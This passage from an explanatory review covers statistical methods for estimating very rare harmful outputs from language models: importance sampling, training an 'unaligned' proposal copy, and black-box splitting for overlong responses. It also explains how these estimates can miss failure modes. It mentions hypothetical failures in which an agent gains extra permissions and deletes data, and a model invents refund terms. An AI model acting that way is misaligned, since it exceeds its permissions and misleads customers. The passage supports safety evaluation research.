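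The judge's errors also limit how small a risk can be estimated. If the judge wrongly flags one harmless response in 10,000, a question with no real risk will appear to have an output risk of 10⁻⁴, however good the proposal is. Angell and colleagues acknowledge that judges make mistakes, but they don't measure the false-positive rate at this level. Estimating very rare harms this way would require a judge with a false-positive rate lower than the probability of the harm.

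### From one prompt to many

Even an accurate estimate of output risk for one wording of a request can be a poor guide to the risk for another wording. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the questions 25 times each, without trying to make the new versions adversarial. The estimated risk often changed by several powers of ten, and in one case it rose from 5 × 10⁻¹² to 0.0015.

They then used the individual estimates to predict the worst result on other prompts. If F is the share of prompts whose output risk is at or below some threshold, the chance that at least one of n new prompts exceeds the threshold is

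1 − Fⁿ

For example, if 1% of the shop's prompts have an output risk above 0.1, there is a 63% chance that 100 new prompts will include at least one of them. The researchers estimated F from 30% of the 7,725 rewordings and predicted the results on the other 70% well. But this was a fairly easy test if they divided the individual rewordings at random, as their description suggests, because nearly every original question would then have versions in both groups.

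This step also addresses a weakness in Jones and colleagues' forecasts, which needed f(x) for every test prompt and mostly relied on the probability of a fixed sentence. Importance sampling can produce an estimate that covers every harmful response the judge recognises. But it requires access to the model's weights (the numbers set during training), so an outsider testing a commercial chatbot can't use it.

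### Training the proposal

Changing a model along a single internal direction may not be enough to produce a one-in-a-billion response. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) train a copy of the model to fail more often and use the copy as the proposal. Each response's weight is again its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the copy.

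Training needs a signal before the copy has ever failed, so Yang and colleagues use a quantity that tends to rise as the failure becomes more likely. For instance, to estimate how often an agent will gain extra permissions and then delete important data, they suggest rewarding delete commands. Some rewarded runs won't be real failures because the agent lacked permission, but these count as zero in the final estimate. A penalty keeps the copy from drifting too far from the original, and the program strengthens the penalty when the weights become uneven.

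Their formula for the estimate's error explains what makes a proposal good. If a share r of the copy's N responses are failures, then

(relative standard error)² = [(1 − r) + χ²] / (N × r)

χ² measures how differently the copy and the original divide their failures among the various ways of failing. It is zero when the proportions match. If half the copy's responses are failures and the proportions match exactly, 128 responses give a standard error of 9%, whether the original model fails once in 1,000 responses or once in a billion. In ordinary sampling, r is the failure probability itself, so a 10% standard error at a probability of 10⁻⁹ takes about 10¹¹ responses.

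The researchers chose artificial failures so that they could check such small values. Most of these failures were the appearance of a particular token somewhere in the response. The researchers could get accurate reference values by adding up the probability the model gave the token at each step, without waiting for it to appear. They tested more than 300 of these failures on GPT-2 Small and a Gemma 2 model with about 2.6 billion parameters.

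For single-token events with probabilities from 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, the method was on average more than 800 times as efficient as ordinary sampling, even with training included. With 128 responses per estimate on GPT-2, the error for events below 10⁻⁷ stayed within a factor of about 16 in 95% of repeated runs, on average. This is the best evidence so far that an output risk near one in a billion can be estimated. But the appearance of a chosen token is much easier to define than a harmful plan, and a good training signal for each event was known in advance.

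### Testing through a chat window

*Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) estimates prompt risk without access to the target's weights or token probabilities. Its method, RareTrap, looks for responses that waste computing power by running far too long or repeating themselves endlessly.

A second, openly available language model defines the prompt distribution. The program draws 200 random numbers, uses that model's embeddings to turn them into 40 tokens, and sends the text to the target. The numbers come from a known bell curve, so the distribution of prompts is well defined, but the prompts may not resemble anything a person would type.

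RareTrap uses no importance weights. It multiplies a series of larger probabilities, as in this estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.6, where a failure was a response of at least 20,000 tokens:

1. The program sent 1,000 random prompts and kept the 100 with the longest responses. The cutoff was 878 tokens.
2. It made small random changes to the numbers behind those prompts, rejecting changes that brought the response below the cutoff. After 900 more tests, it again had 1,000 cases and kept the top tenth, now above 1,719 tokens.
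3. It repeated this once more and reached 8,118 tokens.
4. In the last set of 1,000 cases, about a third reached 20,000 tokens.

The estimate from 3,700 tests is 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.335, or about 1 in 3,000. GPT-5.4 exceeded the same length on about 1.3% of prompts, nearly always because its hidden reasoning used the whole allowance.

On open-weight models, the researchers compared RareTrap with random sampling in four configurations, and the average estimates fell within the expected range in all four. They don't claim accuracy for much rarer failures. The two commercial models are also a harder case. The method assumes that each prompt has one fixed response, but these models ran with their usual randomness, so a prompt could survive a round because of one unusually long response.

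Changing the model that defines the prompts sometimes changed the estimate a hundredfold. Both estimates could be correct, because each model defines a different distribution of prompts and therefore a different prompt risk. So, as Eshra and colleagues say, "1 in 3,000" is useful for comparing models on the same prompts, but not for estimating how often Anthropic's customers will see the problem.

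The method also needs a failure that can be measured in degrees. A 2,000-token response is partway to a 20,000-token one, but the shop's model either states a false refund term or doesn't. If a prompt that almost works gets the same score as one that never could, the program has no basis for choosing which to keep.

### Which mistakes should cost more?

Researchers can compare these estimators only after deciding how bad each kind of error is. Wu and Hilton used the Itakura–Saito loss, which for a true probability p and an estimate p̂ is

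p/p̂ − ln(p/p̂) − 1

The loss is larger for underestimates than for overestimates. It is 6.7 when an estimate is ten times too low and 1.4 when it is ten times too high. A search that finds no failure gives an estimate of zero, which has an infinite loss. Wu and Hilton avoided infinite losses by adjusting every method's estimates with a formula fitted to the true probabilities of other tokens.

Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, a paper from July 2026, object that a real tester has no true probabilities to fit such a formula to. The adjusted results can make an estimator look more usable than it would be in practice. They propose a different loss:

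∫ (t − p) / (t + ε)^α dt, taken from t = p to t = p̂

The small number ε keeps the loss finite when the estimate is zero. Values of α above 1.5 make the loss larger for underestimates than for overestimates, and values below 1.5 do the reverse. Researchers still need the true probability to calculate the score, but they no longer have to alter the estimates first.

The choice of α can change which method scores best. Parulekar and Liu built an estimator that, like RareTrap, works through a series of levels, but searches over the model's internal activity instead of prompts. When both kinds of error were weighted about equally, their estimator did better than Wu and Hilton's recombination method on two of the three small models and nearly tied on the third. When underestimates were weighted much more heavily, the recombination method could score better, because it tends to overestimate. A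 developer looking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it, though perhaps not if few staff are available to investigate alarms.

Yang and colleagues avoid another common measure, relative squared error, for a similar reason. An estimator that always returns zero has an error of 1 on this measure, while an estimate ten times too high has an error of 81. Instead, they report how many powers of ten the error stays within in 95% of runs. Each group uses a different measure, so their main accuracy figures can't be directly compared.

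### Do these methods need fewer than 1/p tests?

If a failure has probability p, random sampling needs about 1/p tests on average to produce one failure, and about 100/p to estimate the failure rate with a 10% relative standard error. Methods designed for rare failures need fewer tests under some conditions.

| Method | Risk estimated | Access needed | Evidence of a saving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wu and Hilton | Prompt | Weights | 65,536 calls for probabilities of 10⁻⁹ to 10⁻⁵, on very small models |
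| Angell and colleagues | Output | Weights | 10 to 20 times fewer samples, checked down to about 10⁻⁴ |
| Yang and colleagues | Output | Weights | Over 800 times as efficient at 10⁻⁷ to 10⁻⁹, for chosen tokens |
| Eshra and colleagues | Prompt | Chat only | Small in number of tests at 10⁻⁴, potentially large for rarer failures |

The case that a rare failure's probability can be estimated is strongest for output risk when the tester has the model's weights. For harmful responses, the efficiency gains are confirmed only at moderately low probabilities. The evidence for probabilities near one in a billion comes from failures that are easy to check.

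For prompt risk, the answer depends on the prompt distribution and on how rare the failure is. RareTrap's 3,700 tests are slightly more than the 3,000 or so that random sampling would need, on average, to find one overlong response from Claude Sonnet 4.6. The benefit at this level is precision. With 3,700 random prompts, the standard error would be about 90% of the estimate. RareTrap's would be about 17% if the cases within each round were independent, and somewhat more in practice because they aren't. Each further factor of ten in rarity adds only about 900 tests, so the saving should grow quickly, but nobody has verified this for much rarer failures. (The paper's lowest figure, 200 tests, comes from cases where at least a tenth of random prompts failed and the program didn't need the later rounds.)

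Jones and colleagues' forecasts reduce the number of prompts a tester needs, but the tester still has to measure f(x) for each one. If f(x) is 10⁻⁴, measuring it by sampling takes about 10,000 responses per expected failure. Combining the forecasts' extrapolation across prompts with importance sampling on each prompt would reduce both the number of prompts and the number of responses per prompt.

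These savings don't apply to the prompt risk from an attacker who invents new methods, because nobody can write down the distribution of the attacker's prompts.

### When the proposal misses a way of failing

Suppose the shop's model has a one-in-a-million chance of inventing a refund term in response to a certain customer message. Half of that risk comes from misreading the policy, and half from copying a false promise from the message. The tester trains a proposal that misreads the policy in half its responses but copies the promise only once in a billion.

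In a run of 500 responses, about 250 misread the policy, and each has a weight of one in a million. The estimate is therefore 0.5 in a million, half the true value. Testers can't detect this underestimate from the data, because all the observed weights are equal. About once in two million runs, a copied promise appears with a weight of 500 and raises the estimate to about 1, which would mean that failure is certain.

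If the two ways of failing contribute equally to the risk, the usual estimate is off by only a factor of two. If copied promises made up 99% of the risk, it would be 100 times too low. Yang and colleagues warn that their diagnostic for uneven weights, the effective sample size, can't detect this error because it uses only the failures that the proposal produced. Their penalty can't correct it either if the training signal ignores one way of failing. A good signal must therefore cover every important way of failing, even if it also rewards many harmless responses.

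Other methods can also miss failures. RareTrap may discard a prompt early because its response is short, even though a small change to the prompt would have produced a different kind of runaway response. Angell and colleagues' less safe model may often give one kind of harmful answer but rarely the kinds the original model would give. Testers can run several proposals built on different ideas and look for failures that only one of them finds, but all of the proposals could miss the same failure.

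A partial safeguard is to take some complete responses, say one in ten, from the original model. No weight can then exceed 10, so a single copied promise can't raise the estimate to 1. But the tester would see a copied promise only about once in 20 million responses, compared with once in two million from the original model alone. The tester still needs at least as many tests as with random sampling for a way of failing that the proposal doesn't favour.
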